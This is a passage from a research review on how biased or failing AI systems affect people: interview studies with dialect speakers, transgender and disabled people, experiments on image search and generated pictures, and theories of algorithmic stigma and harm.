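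To explain why people blame themselves for a machine's mistake, Liang and Wassink draw on research by Bhattacharyya and Berdahl about women of colour at work. Women whose colleagues overlooked them or ignored their culture tended to feel shame, because the slight was ambiguous. Women whose colleagues confused them with someone else or treated them as exotic were more often angry at the people responsible. A misheard command resembles the first kind of slight, since the speaker may have mumbled. A photograph labelled "gorilla" is not ambiguous in this way, and Jacky Alciné complained directly to Google. The diary study only partly fits this explanation, because half of its participants were angry. Perhaps they felt less doubt because they had already decided what caused the errors.

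Both studies also show why an average error rate is a poor guide to what users experience. Suppose an assistant mishears one user's commands 5% of the time and another's 10% of the time. If both give ten commands a day and errors occur at random, the first has an error-free day about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and the second about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Real errors are less random. A Gulf Coast participant reported that Siri calls the wrong person when asked for contacts whose names have Black cultural roots, so the failure recurs with the same friends and relatives.

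Smaller studies describe similar experiences. Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, used flyers to recruit 16 people in Pittsburgh, giving preference to those with more than one language or culture. They asked each person to draw their voice assistant as a person. One woman drew the harm as red sparks bursting out of it. The study only included people who had already had bad experiences, so it can show what those experiences are like but not how common they are. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* studied Black older adults who used a voice assistant to look for health information. Its title compares using one to switching between dialects.

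### Transgender people on gender recognition

For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people by telephone about what they thought of automatic gender recognition. This was a year before Scheuerman's team tested how well commercial services classify transgender people's faces. The researchers found participants through Facebook groups, professional contacts and fliers in community centres, and three of the 13 worked in technology. The interviewers described possible uses in marketing, security and robots, and asked participants how they would feel if the system got their gender right or wrong.

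All 13 interviewees had serious concerns, including that governments could use this kind of classification to track transgender people, and none could think of a benefit to users. None had experienced it themselves, so the interviews record how they expected to feel, whereas the travellers ProPublica interviewed about airport scanners described what had happened to them.

Seven participants thought a machine's mistake would be worse than a person's, three thought it would be the same and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven already experienced such mistakes constantly, and one described misgendering as "death by a thousand paper cuts". Others pointed out that you can correct a person. Several feared that a computer's judgement would seem objective. One man said that software would "rub it in my face even more", because its conclusion would look like precise mathematical analysis.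 One woman who expected to mind a machine's mistake less said she would just think "this machine is stupid" and conclude something about its designers.

The same wrong label could hurt one person and amuse another, depending on how much authority they give the machine. An audit that counts wrong labels can't detect this difference. As accuracy improves, harm might not fall in proportion to the errors, because people may trust the system more and take its remaining mistakes more seriously.

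Participants also wanted different remedies. One technologist argued that adding categories would not help because appearance does not reveal gender. Others wanted systems to let them state or confirm their gender before acting on it. Another technologist suggested that software should "just ask" for pronouns, and hoped that well-designed technology could be empowering. A woman preferred a robot that would ask her name and use that instead of pronouns. Adding a third option to a classifier's list would satisfy few of them, since the system would still infer their gender instead of asking.

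*MisgenderMender* (2024) reports an anonymous survey of 33 gender-diverse people about their experience of misgendering. Most had encountered it on social media, and about a quarter in news articles, biographies and AI-generated content. The survey recruited people through social media, Queer in AI and an international society of non-binary scientists, so the respondents probably knew more about AI than most transgender people do. It also asked where they would want software to detect, correct or hide misgendering. Software needs the right pronoun to correct a wrong one, so anyone who wants that service needs an accurate record of their gender rather than no record.

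### Disabled people on chatbots and generated images

Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults for *I wouldn’t say offensive but*. A recruitment company found the participants, who each received $450 for about three hours. Twenty were blind and 19 had difficulty with mobility, though people could name more than one disability. Each group began by asking a chatbot for things such as a story about "a person with disabilities completing a task", then questioned it about its answers.

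In one of the chatbot's stories, a man in a wheelchair could not cross the street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him. In another, people laughed at a man with no legs until he became a successful comedian and bought two new legs. When participants asked about invisible disabilities, the chatbot produced a girl without arms or legs. One wheelchair user connected the stories in which people move disabled characters with his experience of strangers pushing his chair out of their way in grocery shops.

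Participants rarely called any of this offensive or toxic, the terms developers often use when they ask people to rate a chatbot's output. They kept such words for the worst cases and suggested 33 other terms, including "assumptive", "violation of autonomy" and "stripping of identity". A test that measures only toxicity would therefore miss most of what these participants objected to.

Participants also objected to some favourable portrayals as "inspiration porn", a term that the disability activist Stella Young popularised for stories that use disabled people to inspire a mostly non-disabled audience. The chatbot gave disabled characters implausible abilities or made them the best at their jobs without explaining why. One participant compared this to news reports that marvel at someone for writing a book while blind. Praise for ordinary things implies that the audience expected less. Another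 participant felt that such stories leave disabled people no reason to exist except to inspire others. Software that scores text as positive or negative would probably not have flagged these stories, or Gemini's profile of Sunita Kamble, the invented entrepreneur whose admirable career was all about her caste.

Repetition mattered here as well. After a series of misleading stories, a wheelchair user said, "this is becoming too brutal for me". Another participant thought that because the chatbot was better than earlier ones, "when it fails, it fails worse". Hamidi's interviewees had a similar fear that people would defer to a machine's judgement.

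The opening requests probably made the stories worse. Asking for a story about "a person with disabilities" encourages the chatbot to make disability the plot, and few users ask for such a story. The chatbot also dates from 2023 or earlier. Newer models may write better stories, but this study's account of what people object to does not depend on one model.

Mack (2024), in *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, reports on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people discussed AI-generated images. The participants found that the models repeatedly produced one reductive type for each disability, much as Lichtenberg and colleagues later found in their audit. They also disliked having to reword prompts repeatedly to get varied results. They suggested, among other things, showing several different images for each prompt and publishing the prompt alongside the image. Mack, Jiang and colleagues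 (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, have since studied how software could help users notice such stereotypes themselves.

Later studies give disabled people more control over the questions. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (2025), 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs wrote and edited their own prompts, as they would in everyday use. They identified harms that combined disability with race and class. In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) asked three disability organisations in richer and poorer parts of the world to define good representation.

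Disabled people also have reasons to keep using tools that misportray them. In *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it* (2026), 20 people in seven focus groups were sceptical of generative AI, but many kept using it out of necessity, because it helped them to communicate and do things without assistance. Some found that it preserved and validated their identities.

The evidence conflicts on whether developers can rely on a language model, rather than disabled people, to judge whether a text is ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) reports that models recognised some ableism, but explained it with wrong assumptions and in a judgemental tone. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants agreed as much with GPT-4o's annotations as with those of trained members of the disability community. The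 later result is encouraging for spotting and correcting ableist phrases, but it does not show that a model would have noticed inspiration porn in its own stories. StereoTales also found models more lenient than people on several kinds of stereotype.

### South Asian participants on image generators

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues asked 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) to judge generated images. They recruited through academic mailing lists, cultural institutions and their own contacts, and invited 52 of the 219 people who responded. Each participant joined two 90-minute discussions with others from the same country and suggested prompts between the two. The researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts, ran each through two of four image generators, and showed participants four images for each of four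 or five prompts.

Participants identified three failures. Sometimes the generator failed to recognise the subject. Sometimes it substituted a more dominant culture's version, such as showing every "South Asian wedding" as a north Indian Hindu one (an invented example). Sometimes it recognised the subject but portrayed it through clichés. One Pakistani participant separated these problems, asking first whether the model understood the request and then whether the picture looked "Orientalist", a word that refers to a Western tradition of portraying Asia as backward, passive and exotic.

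Adding pictures of a mosque to the training data may teach a generator to draw it, but could make the clichés worse if outsiders took those pictures for tourists. Accuracy tests are also better suited to checking whether a generator can draw a particular place or person than to judging how it portrays a group. Participants expected the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore or the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi to look right, but they did not think there was one correct picture of a South Asian family.

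The speech studies show a similar difference. Participants who spoke a dialect took nonsensical transcripts of their words as a sign that the designers had not thought of people like them, even though the transcripts contained no stereotype and an offensive-content filter would not flag them.

Qadri and colleagues note that their South Asian participants may largely have been urban and upper-class, since 17 of the 36 were academics and all spoke English. The researchers also did not recruit systematically by caste. A group like this could easily overlook the caste stereotypes that Singh and colleagues later found in generated images.

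### Disagreement within the groups

Members of a group often disagree about the same output. Mengesha and colleagues asked participants whether they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand their racial group. Of the 28 who answered, 15 agreed, four were neutral and nine disagreed, eight of them strongly. All 28 had blamed errors on the way they spoke. Some of those who disagreed may have been thinking of their region, since as many participants thought of location as of race when an error occurred.

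Others notice the exclusion and do not mind much. The Gulf Coast participant with the "white voice" knew that voice technology, like most things, was not made for everyone, but added, "I don't take stuff that deep". Liang and Wassink see a paradox in someone who analyses the exclusion clearly and finds it unremarkable. The participant may have got used to unfair treatment, or may have more important things to worry about. Researchers who look for hidden harm in every indifferent answer will always find some, but the interview doesn't show which explanation is right.

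Three-quarters of Liang and Wassink's participants were willing to give voice samples to improve the software, ranging from 62% in Atlanta to 88% in Miami Beach. Their willingness does not mean they were indifferent to its failures. One Atlanta participant, whom the failures had left "embarrassed, sad, and defeated", was willing but wanted payment. These participants wanted the software to recognise them, whereas most of the transgender interviewees wanted systems to stop trying to recognise their gender. The difference makes sense, because someone who speaks to a phone has chosen to use it, but a passer-by has not asked a billboard to guess their gender.

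Disabled participants disagreed about how much to expect of software. One thought it was too easy to call a chatbot offensive when "it's AI, you know?" Another answered that kind of excuse by saying that a chatbot has learned from far more material than any person and should do better. People also disagree about labels. According to Gadiraju and colleagues, Bennett and colleagues interviewed screen-reader users who were people of colour or not cisgender, and concluded that image descriptions should represent disability more fully. Leaving out every sensitive label would therefore not have met these users' needs.

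Margalit's presumption in favour of vulnerable minorities' own interpretation is hard to apply when their interpretations differ. A developer who consults one representative, or takes a majority vote, would hide the disagreement. Letting each user choose whether software describes their gender or disability would respect that disagreement better, but this works only for people who know the software is describing them.

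### Who took part and who did not

Nearly all these studies recruited people who already had a reason to take part, and some required a history of bad experiences, so they may overstate how common such experiences are. Liang and Wassink may understate it, because they included only regular users of voice technology and so missed anyone who had given up on it.

The questions may have influenced what people reported. Liang and Wassink's list of difficulties included exclusion by culture, ethnicity or race, and some people who ticked it might not have described a misheard command that way unprompted. Liang and Wassink consulted a Black community advisory board in Seattle on the wording, which made the questions more relevant, but the list still suggested the answer. Gadiraju's moderators likewise asked whether an answer could be seen as harmful. Participants who then declined to call it offensive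 are more convincing because the question had invited them to criticise it.

Google staff also worked on the diary study, the chatbot focus groups and the South Asian study. All three studies include criticism of the kind of technology Google sells, so there is no obvious sign that the staff held back. But the diary study's data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how the researchers sorted the answers.

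None of these studies asked a comparison group the same questions. White speakers of standard English also get frustrated when their phones mishear them, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that trouble with dialling contacts might be equally common among them. Asking both groups the same questions after the same number of recognition errors would show whether being misheard feels worse to people who suspect their dialect is the reason. Wenzel and Kaufman cite a controlled experiment on voice assistants that found effects on marginalised users' self-consciousness, self-esteem and mood.

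## Experiments on what stereotyped or failing systems do to people

Someone who feels self-conscious after a voice assistant mishears them can't know how they would have felt if it had understood. Experiments provide that comparison by randomly assigning people to see stereotyped or balanced pictures, or to use a device that fails often or rarely. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups afterwards is good evidence that the system's output caused it.

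Researchers have looked for both pragmatic harm, which is a measurable change in people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group, and the experiential harm that interviewees had described. Either can occur without the other. For example, pictures of male engineers might lower people's estimates of how many engineers are women without upsetting anybody.

### Image search and beliefs about jobs

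Much of the evidence on beliefs comes from four teams who audited image search and then showed volunteers sets of pictures with different shares of women. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) did this first, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. Metaxa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison and added race in *An Image of Society*. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched for "person" in dozens of countries for *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*. *Online images amplify gender bias*, by Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), covered the most categories, from jobs to roles such as "neighbour" and "friend".

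| Audit | What they searched for | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 45 occupations, July 2013 | US workforce | 45% women in the pictures where half the workers are women |
| Metaxa and colleagues | Common occupations | US workforce, 2020 | 42% women where half the workers are women; 16% people of colour where 22% of workers are |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio | "Person", in 37 countries and later 52 | National index of gender inequality | More men in less equal countries (correlation about 0.5) |
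| Guilbeault and colleagues | 3,495 social categories, August 2020 | US census figures for 685 occupations | Average occupation 57.5% men in the pictures and 54% in the census |

The average gaps from labour statistics are modest, but some jobs have much larger ones. According to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), women made up 11% of the people in pictures for "CEO" and 27% of American chief executives. Kay and colleagues found that the results leaned towards men in general and also seemed to exaggerate whichever gender was in the majority, although the evidence for the exaggeration was borderline. Male-dominated jobs come out worst, they explain, because both tendencies add men, while in female-dominated jobs the two roughly cancel out.

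The correlation with national inequality is 0.5, so inequality accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries (0.5² = 0.25). Hungary's and Turkey's results were about 90% men and Iceland's about half, but Belgium's were about 70% women.

Guilbeault and colleagues also found that news text about the same occupations was closer to gender-neutral than the pictures, probably because text can leave gender out. They then asked 2,500 people which gender they expected in each category. The pictures were only slightly more male than people expected, so image searches may mostly confirm what users already think.

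Kay and colleagues tested whether pictures can also change beliefs. They asked online workers what percentage of people in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same workers a page of pictures for each job, with the balance of women and men altered, and immediately asked for the percentage again. On average, the pictures determined about 7% of the second estimate. For example, showing eight women instead of four on a page of eight pictures raises the share of women by 50 percentage points and the estimate by about 3.5 (0.07 × 50).

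The workers had good reason not to change their estimates much, because their first ones already tracked labour statistics closely. The two-week gap came before they saw the pictures, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted.

People also preferred stereotyped pictures. Participants whom Kay and colleagues asked to choose a picture for a business presentation tended to pick a person of the gender more common in the job. They also rated a page of search results more highly when its gender balance fitted the stereotype. Participants still preferred the stereotyped picture after the researchers allowed for how professional or provocative each one looked. Quality could have been part of the reason for the preference, because many pictures of women in male-dominated jobs were poor. The researchers call this the "sexy construction worker problem", after sexualised pictures of women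 who almost certainly did not work in construction. A search engine that learns from clicks could therefore drift towards stereotyped results, and users might like balanced results less.

Guilbeault and colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans to search online, and 423 people completed the task. One group used Google to find and upload pictures of 22 occupations, another uploaded written descriptions from Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

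The researchers compared how strong these associations were, whichever gender they favoured. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were 0.06 stronger among people who had searched for pictures than in either of the other groups. People who had read news text did not differ from the control group. Some occupations showed larger differences. "Model", for example, scored −0.32 among those who had found text and −0.62 among those who had found pictures. However, participants gave each rating just after choosing a picture, and the question was about "the occupation being described", so some may have been describing the picture rather than their belief about the job.

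Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair ideas, in this case men with science and women with the liberal arts. Three days later, only those who had searched for pictures still showed a stronger bias than the control group. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an effect can last, but it is weak. Immediately after the task, the picture group's bias was not significantly stronger than the text group's. Psychologists also dispute the test's reliability, and Guilbeault and colleagues call this result only suggestive.

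The largest changes came from jobs that participants knew nothing about. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans pictures of four obscure professions: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (a wig-maker). Each participant saw some of the professions, chosen at random, with 90% men, as in Hungary's results for "person", and the others with equal numbers of men and women, as in Iceland's. Before and after seeing the pictures, participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job.

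After the balanced pictures, 58% of the answers were "a woman", compared with 31% after the male-dominated ones. Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant, and picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often if they had seen balanced pictures. Participants had assumed from the start that these workers were men, and the male-dominated pictures did not significantly change that, so most of the difference came from the balanced ones. In a second experiment, with 137 people, pictures showing 90% men did shift answers towards men, and pictures showing 70% women produced a larger shift towards women. A third experiment, with 128 people, gave similar results.

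Participants gave all of these answers right after a single viewing. They also behaved quite reasonably, since they had no other information about who makes wigs. The hiring result is more troubling, because the share of men in a trade doesn't show which of two applicants would be better at it. But a participant who has just said that perukers are mostly men may choose a man to be consistent, with no real job at stake.

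Metaxa and colleagues studied how image search results affect people who might want to enter an occupation. They varied the shares of women and people of colour in the results, then measured participants' impressions of the occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it. Both shares affected their responses, as did participants' own race and gender. The same page of results may therefore discourage some viewers while only slightly misinforming others.

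### Generated pictures of financial managers

Image generators can produce more skewed results than search engines. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion for a headshot of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs.

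In one experiment, 100 participants repeatedly saw photographs of six people (a white, an Asian and a Black man, and a white, an Asian and a Black woman) and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. Some participants then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, about as long as people look at an image on a phone. A control group viewed abstract patterns instead. Everyone then repeated the task.

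After seeing the generated managers, participants chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before. In the control group, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The net effect was about seven percentage points, with a margin of error from one point to 13. The share of choices going to Black men fell from 6.6% to 5.6%, and the share going to Asian women from 20.2% to 17.1%. The choices had no correct answer, so the experiment shows a shift in judgement rather than a mistake. A follow-up experiment found the same shift, but neither experiment tested how long it lasts.

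Another of their experiments suggests that repeatedly seeing biased software's answers can make people more biased. Participants judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall. Half the arrays were sadder, but people who saw them only briefly called 53% of them sad. Software trained on those answers called 65% of new arrays sad. New participants called about 50% of the arrays sad before they encountered the software. They then gave their own answer each time before seeing the software's, and by the last round they called 61% sad. When the researchers told other participants that the software's answers came from a person, those participants' bias also grew, but by less.

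This experiment shows that people can pick up a bias from software in a single session, and that they pick up more of it when they know the source is a machine. It can't show that stereotypes spread in the same way, because sad faces are not a social group. In a related task, participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

### Objects wrongly recognised in photographs

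Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, studied which mistakes by photo software people see as stereotypes. They asked 80 Americans about the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a picture collection that researchers have also used to test captioning systems. More than half of those asked about a handbag linked it with women, and more than half of those asked about a truck linked it with men. Only 13 objects passed that threshold, and nobody linked keyboards, carrots or traffic lights with either gender.

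In earlier audits, researchers had treated any link between gender and an object as a stereotype, including one between men and keyboards. The survey suggests that ordinary viewers would not recognise some of the differences these audits count as stereotypes. People who did see a stereotype often disagreed about what it was. Their explanations for linking cats with women included "cat lady" and the use of "cougar" for a woman.

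Wang and colleagues then divided errors into three kinds. Software that wrongly finds an oven in a picture of a woman reinforces a stereotype. The same mistake in a picture of a man violates it, and wrongly finding a bowl in a picture of a woman is neutral. They showed 600 people a page of search results with one of these patterns and asked them to imagine it came from their own phone. They then measured participants' beliefs about women and men and attitudes towards them. To measure behaviour, they asked participants to tag and caption pictures, as online workers do to produce training data for new systems.

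The researchers expected people who saw the stereotyped errors to give more stereotyped answers. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

### Why the results on beliefs clash

Image search results changed people's beliefs in several experiments, but mislabelled photographs did not. Differences between the experiments explain much of this conflict.

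Pictures of people at work seem to give participants evidence about the question they are then asked. If nine out of ten perukers on a page are men, it is sensible to guess that most perukers are men. When a phone detects an oven where there is none, the user can see the mistake and gets no such evidence about women. People can recognise a stereotype in an error without believing the stereotype any more than they did before.

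Familiarity matters too, as Wang and colleagues point out. A simple model treats a new estimate as a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old belief + w × share in the pictures,

where w is the weight that a person gives to the pictures. For the familiar jobs that Kay and colleagues tested, w was about 0.07. It should be much higher for perukers, because most people have no earlier belief worth keeping. Americans have heard that women belong in the kitchen all their lives, so one more page of ovens adds almost nothing.

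The form of the question can also make an effect look bigger. Vlasceanu and Amodio asked participants to choose between a man and a woman, so someone whose estimate of the share of women rose from 45% to 55% would switch answers. Their pictures showed either 10% or 50% women, and this 40-point difference produced a 27-point difference in the answers. With a weight of 0.07, it would move a percentage estimate by about three points. Unfamiliar jobs and forced choices probably both contribute to the difference between these results, but no experiment has separated their effects. Wang and colleagues' measures of general attitudes towards women and men were also further removed from what participants had seen.

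The results are therefore compatible. People revise their estimate of who does a job, usually slightly, after seeing pictures of people doing it, but there is no good evidence that a single page of stereotyped mistakes makes them think worse of women.

With about 200 people per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the null result doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the harm to beliefs is too gradual and diffuse for a short experiment to pick up. They may be right, but they would also have found no effect if there were no such harm.

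### Who feels harmed by a labelling error

The same researchers found clearer effects on feelings when they asked 100 people to rate how personally harmful different errors felt, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). Women rated errors that reinforced a stereotype about one point higher than neutral errors, and 0.7 points higher than errors that violated a stereotype. Men's ratings did not differ significantly in either comparison.

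In a second experiment, with a larger collection of pictures, 300 people reported whether errors made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. Women rated stereotyped errors 0.67 points worse than neutral ones, and men rated them 0.33 points worse. Women minded errors that went against a stereotype less than errors that reinforced one, but men minded them more. Things people wear, such as lipstick, explained much of this difference. Participants found it especially harmful for software to detect such an item on the "wrong" gender, and men felt this more strongly than women did.

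Wang and colleagues suggest that some men feel their masculinity is under threat, or are reacting with hostility towards transgender people. They argue that developers should in that case give these complaints less weight, which qualifies the principle that people are the best judges of what harms them. This is reasonable if the explanation is right, but the experiment did not measure why anyone was upset. A transgender man might feel misgendered by software that wrongly detects lipstick on him, and the recruitment platform recorded participants only as male or female. Developers would also struggle to act on the advice, because the software would have to guess a person's gender before it could treat a lipstick error differently for men and women.

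The experiments found strong effects on feelings and none on beliefs partly because their methods differed. In the experiments on feelings, each participant rated several kinds of error and answered direct questions about harm. This makes small differences easier to detect, but it also lets participants see what the study is about. In the experiment on beliefs, each person saw only one kind of error, and the questions did not mention it. A difference of a point or less on a ten-point scale also falls short of the distress that Jacky Alciné or the airport travellers described, probably because most people mind an imagined error involving an oven less than a real insult.

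### A voice assistant that fails by design

*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) included a comparison group, which the interviews with dialect speakers had lacked. A microaggression is a brief, everyday slight, often unintended, that conveys something negative about a person's group. A common example is being asked to repeat yourself because of how you speak.

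The researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white regular users of voice technology through Craigslist pages in five American cities. Over a video call, each participant asked an assistant for things such as the weather, a restaurant or a song. The assistant was really a researcher who listened and played scripted replies in a computer-generated voice, a technique known as "Wizard of Oz". For half the participants, five of the 14 replies were wrong (35.7%). For example, the assistant failed to understand a request for the weather, played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's, and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. The other participants got one wrong reply (7.1%), because people in pilot tests had doubted that a perfect assistant was real.

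Black participants who encountered more errors were more self-conscious than those who encountered few, were in a less positive mood, and had lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their social groups. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30 among Black participants who encountered few errors. White participants' answers differed little between the two conditions. They rated the faulty assistant slightly, but not significantly, higher than the good one. More errors did seem to lower White participants' individual self-esteem, but the drop was smaller than among Black participants.

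Everyone got the same errors, however they spoke, so the difference must come from what participants brought to the conversation. Wenzel and colleagues argue that a misunderstanding reminds Black users of stereotypes about how they speak, while white users attribute it to something else. This fits the self-blame that dialect speakers described to Liang and Wassink. But they report no measure of what participants thought had caused the errors, and few participants in the earlier diary study said that race came to mind when an error occurred. Another explanation is that Black participants had already put up with more failures from their own devices, so five more felt worse. Under either explanation, the same error would hurt Black participants more, but only under the first would they see it as a racial slight.

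The faulty assistant may also have been worse than most real ones. It failed at more than a third of requests, a rate the researchers based on a test in which commercial systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers. But an assistant can often carry out a request despite a wrong word. Wenzel and colleagues took their measurements immediately after the call, and had begun a follow-up study with diaries and usage logs to see what happens in everyday life.

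They also suggest changing how assistants respond to errors. An earlier study by another team, which did not examine race, found that users reacted better to a reply that took responsibility for the mistake than to "Sorry, I didn't get that", which leaves open whose fault it was. If self-blame is part of the harm, a clearer admission of fault might help Black users most, but someone would need to test it with them.

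### Discrimination by an algorithm or by a person

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible. The researchers attributed this to participants being less ready to believe that an algorithm was motivated by prejudice.

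Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, propose that people respond worst when an algorithm seems to sort people by social group the way humans do. In one experiment, 191 women read about a company whose recruiting software had either treated female applicants unfairly or favoured them. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average opinion of the company was 2.53 when the software had been unfair to women and 3.55 when it had favoured them. Women who read about the unfair treatment were also more likely to think that the software had relied on stereotypes, such as that women give up easily. This belief accounted for only about a fifth of the difference in opinion, so most of the reaction may have been to the unfair result itself.

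In another experiment, 366 African Americans read about a hospital chain whose face recognition software had made mistakes when letting new doctors into its buildings. Some participants learned that the developers had trained the software on unrepresentative data. When the mistakes had disadvantaged Black doctors, this explanation lowered participants' willingness to recommend the hospital from 4.04 to 3.24 on a seven-point scale. Participants who did not get the explanation were no less willing to recommend the hospital when the software had disadvantaged Black doctors than when it had favoured them.

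Sarial-Abi and Giannetti report a similar effect when an algorithm used a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, but not when it relied on facts about group averages. They take this as evidence that people object to human-like sorting. Participants may also have reacted to carelessness, since a hospital that buys software trained mostly on white faces has missed an obvious check. The studies with the clearest results compare discrimination with favouritism, or one explanation with another, so they don't show how the same people would have judged a human recruiter or doorman.

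Both sets of findings suggest that people look for prejudice or fault behind an unfair result and react less strongly when they can't find any. That gives companies a reason to say little about what caused an error, as Meta did after Instagram's translation fault.

### Groups and harms that the experiments leave out

Nearly all the experiments on beliefs concern gender, mostly in relation to jobs. Glickman and Sharot also varied race, Metaxa and colleagues included people of colour, and Wenzel and colleagues compared Black and white users. None of these experiments tested stereotypes about caste, disability, religion or migrants. The findings on gender may not apply to these stereotypes, because most people know many women and can compare a picture with their own experience. Someone who has never knowingly met a Dalit or a blind person is more like the participants who had never heard of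 a peruker, and might learn far more from a stereotyped image.

Most participants were Americans who took part online. The volunteers who rated photo errors were mainly white, so the experiments provide little evidence about how women of colour feel about such errors.

Researchers also know little about the effects of exposure over months or years. Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory, developed in research on television, which holds that repeated portrayals gradually shape what viewers think the world is like. On that theory, a small effect could build up with every search. It could also fade within hours, or stop growing once a viewer's beliefs match the pictures. Any build-up would also depend on how often people make relevant searches. According to *Perceptions in Pixels*, fewer than 5% of real image queries are open-ended searches for people. Users of social media and image generators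 may see far more pictures of unnamed people, but not arranged as a page of ten people in the same occupation. A study that followed people for several months and recorded what they saw, with their consent, could start to measure any build-up.

The effects of the most severe outputs are the hardest to test, because an ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers arrange for Black participants to find their own photographs labelled "gorilla", or send transgender travellers through a scanner that marks their bodies as a threat. Experiments can use milder errors, invented companies and pictures of strangers. Evidence of what it is like to be the person in the photograph still comes from the accounts of people such as Alciné, which have no control group for comparison.

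## Why automated categorisation may wrong people: theories and objections

Most people would agree, without experimental evidence, that Jacky Alciné had a legitimate complaint about the word "gorilla". One explanation is that Google could have wronged him without harming him in any way an experiment would detect.

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, borrow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between harms, which set back someone's interests, and wrongs, which treat someone unjustly. Radiation can harm a cancer patient's body without wronging the patient, even when software has chosen the dose. In their example of a wrong without harm, a company's hiring software rejects a qualified applicant for belonging to a legally protected group. The rejection is unjust, but it doesn't set back the applicant's interests, because they already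 disliked the company and happily take a job elsewhere.

Feinberg thought harmless wrongs were rare, and most writers on algorithms use "harm" for both harms and wrongs. The difference matters when comparing theories, because evidence about whether a label harmed someone may not show whether it wronged them.

### From a risk score to lost opportunities

*Conceptualizing Algorithmic Stigmatization* (Andalibi, Pyle and colleagues, 2023) explains the damage with the sociologists Link and Phelan's theory of stigma. Stigma has four elements: people label a difference, link the label to undesirable traits, separate "them" from "us", and lower the labelled group's status or discriminate against it. The elements can occur in any order, but all four must be present, and the people responsible must have social, economic or political power. For example, students who call a lecturer lazy label and stereotype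 the lecturer, but they can rarely do much harm to the lecturer's career.

Their main case is software that predicts which university students will fail or drop out. It may use grades, family income, race, library visits and how often a student logs in to the course website. The score reduces all this to a label, "at risk". Staff may then see the risk as a deficiency in the student and overlook, say, an underfunded school. They may separate the student from others through remedial classes or compulsory meetings with advisers, or suggest a less demanding degree. Finally, teachers and classmates may expect less of the student, who also has fewer courses to choose from.

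This sequence links representational harm to allocative harm. The label portrays the student as a likely failure, and the remedial class then takes up time that could have counted towards a degree. The effect can also run the other way, because a student placed in a remedial class may conclude that the label is right. One university system shows students their risk as a red, yellow or green light. Students in another were told by email that they were "more than likely going to fail", and a student who gives up after such a message makes the prediction come true.

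Andalibi and colleagues built the case from earlier research and collected no new data. One study they cite found that students who received the "at-risk" label more often had a weaker sense of belonging and a lower opinion of their academic ability. But struggling students receive more warnings and might have felt that way anyway. Universities also use these predictions to offer help, and the analysis includes no estimate of how many students stayed enrolled because of that help. A university could test the theory by offering the same tutoring to similar students and telling only some, chosen at random, that software had rated them "at risk".

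Requiring all four elements makes the theory fairly narrow. Google Photos gave Alciné a label that carried a degrading comparison, but nobody separated him from other users or took anything from him. The Dutch benefits affair fits the theory much better. Officials used state power to mark parents as suspected cheats, exclude some from the ordinary repayment plan and take their money.

A second case fits the theory only partly. Instagram hid posts tagged "suicideawareness", and Andalibi and colleagues treat lost visibility as lost status. That is reasonable for a mental health advocate who earns a living through the platform, but less convincing for someone whose post reaches fewer people. If every hidden post counts as a loss of status, the fourth element excludes few cases.

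### What an output does, and what it does to people

Stigma theory covers a long series of events, most of them after the software has finished. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the output itself. It draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who argued that people do things by speaking. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" says some words (the locution) and in doing so makes a request (the illocution). The request may have various effects (the perlocution), such as a neighbour passing the salt or throwing it.

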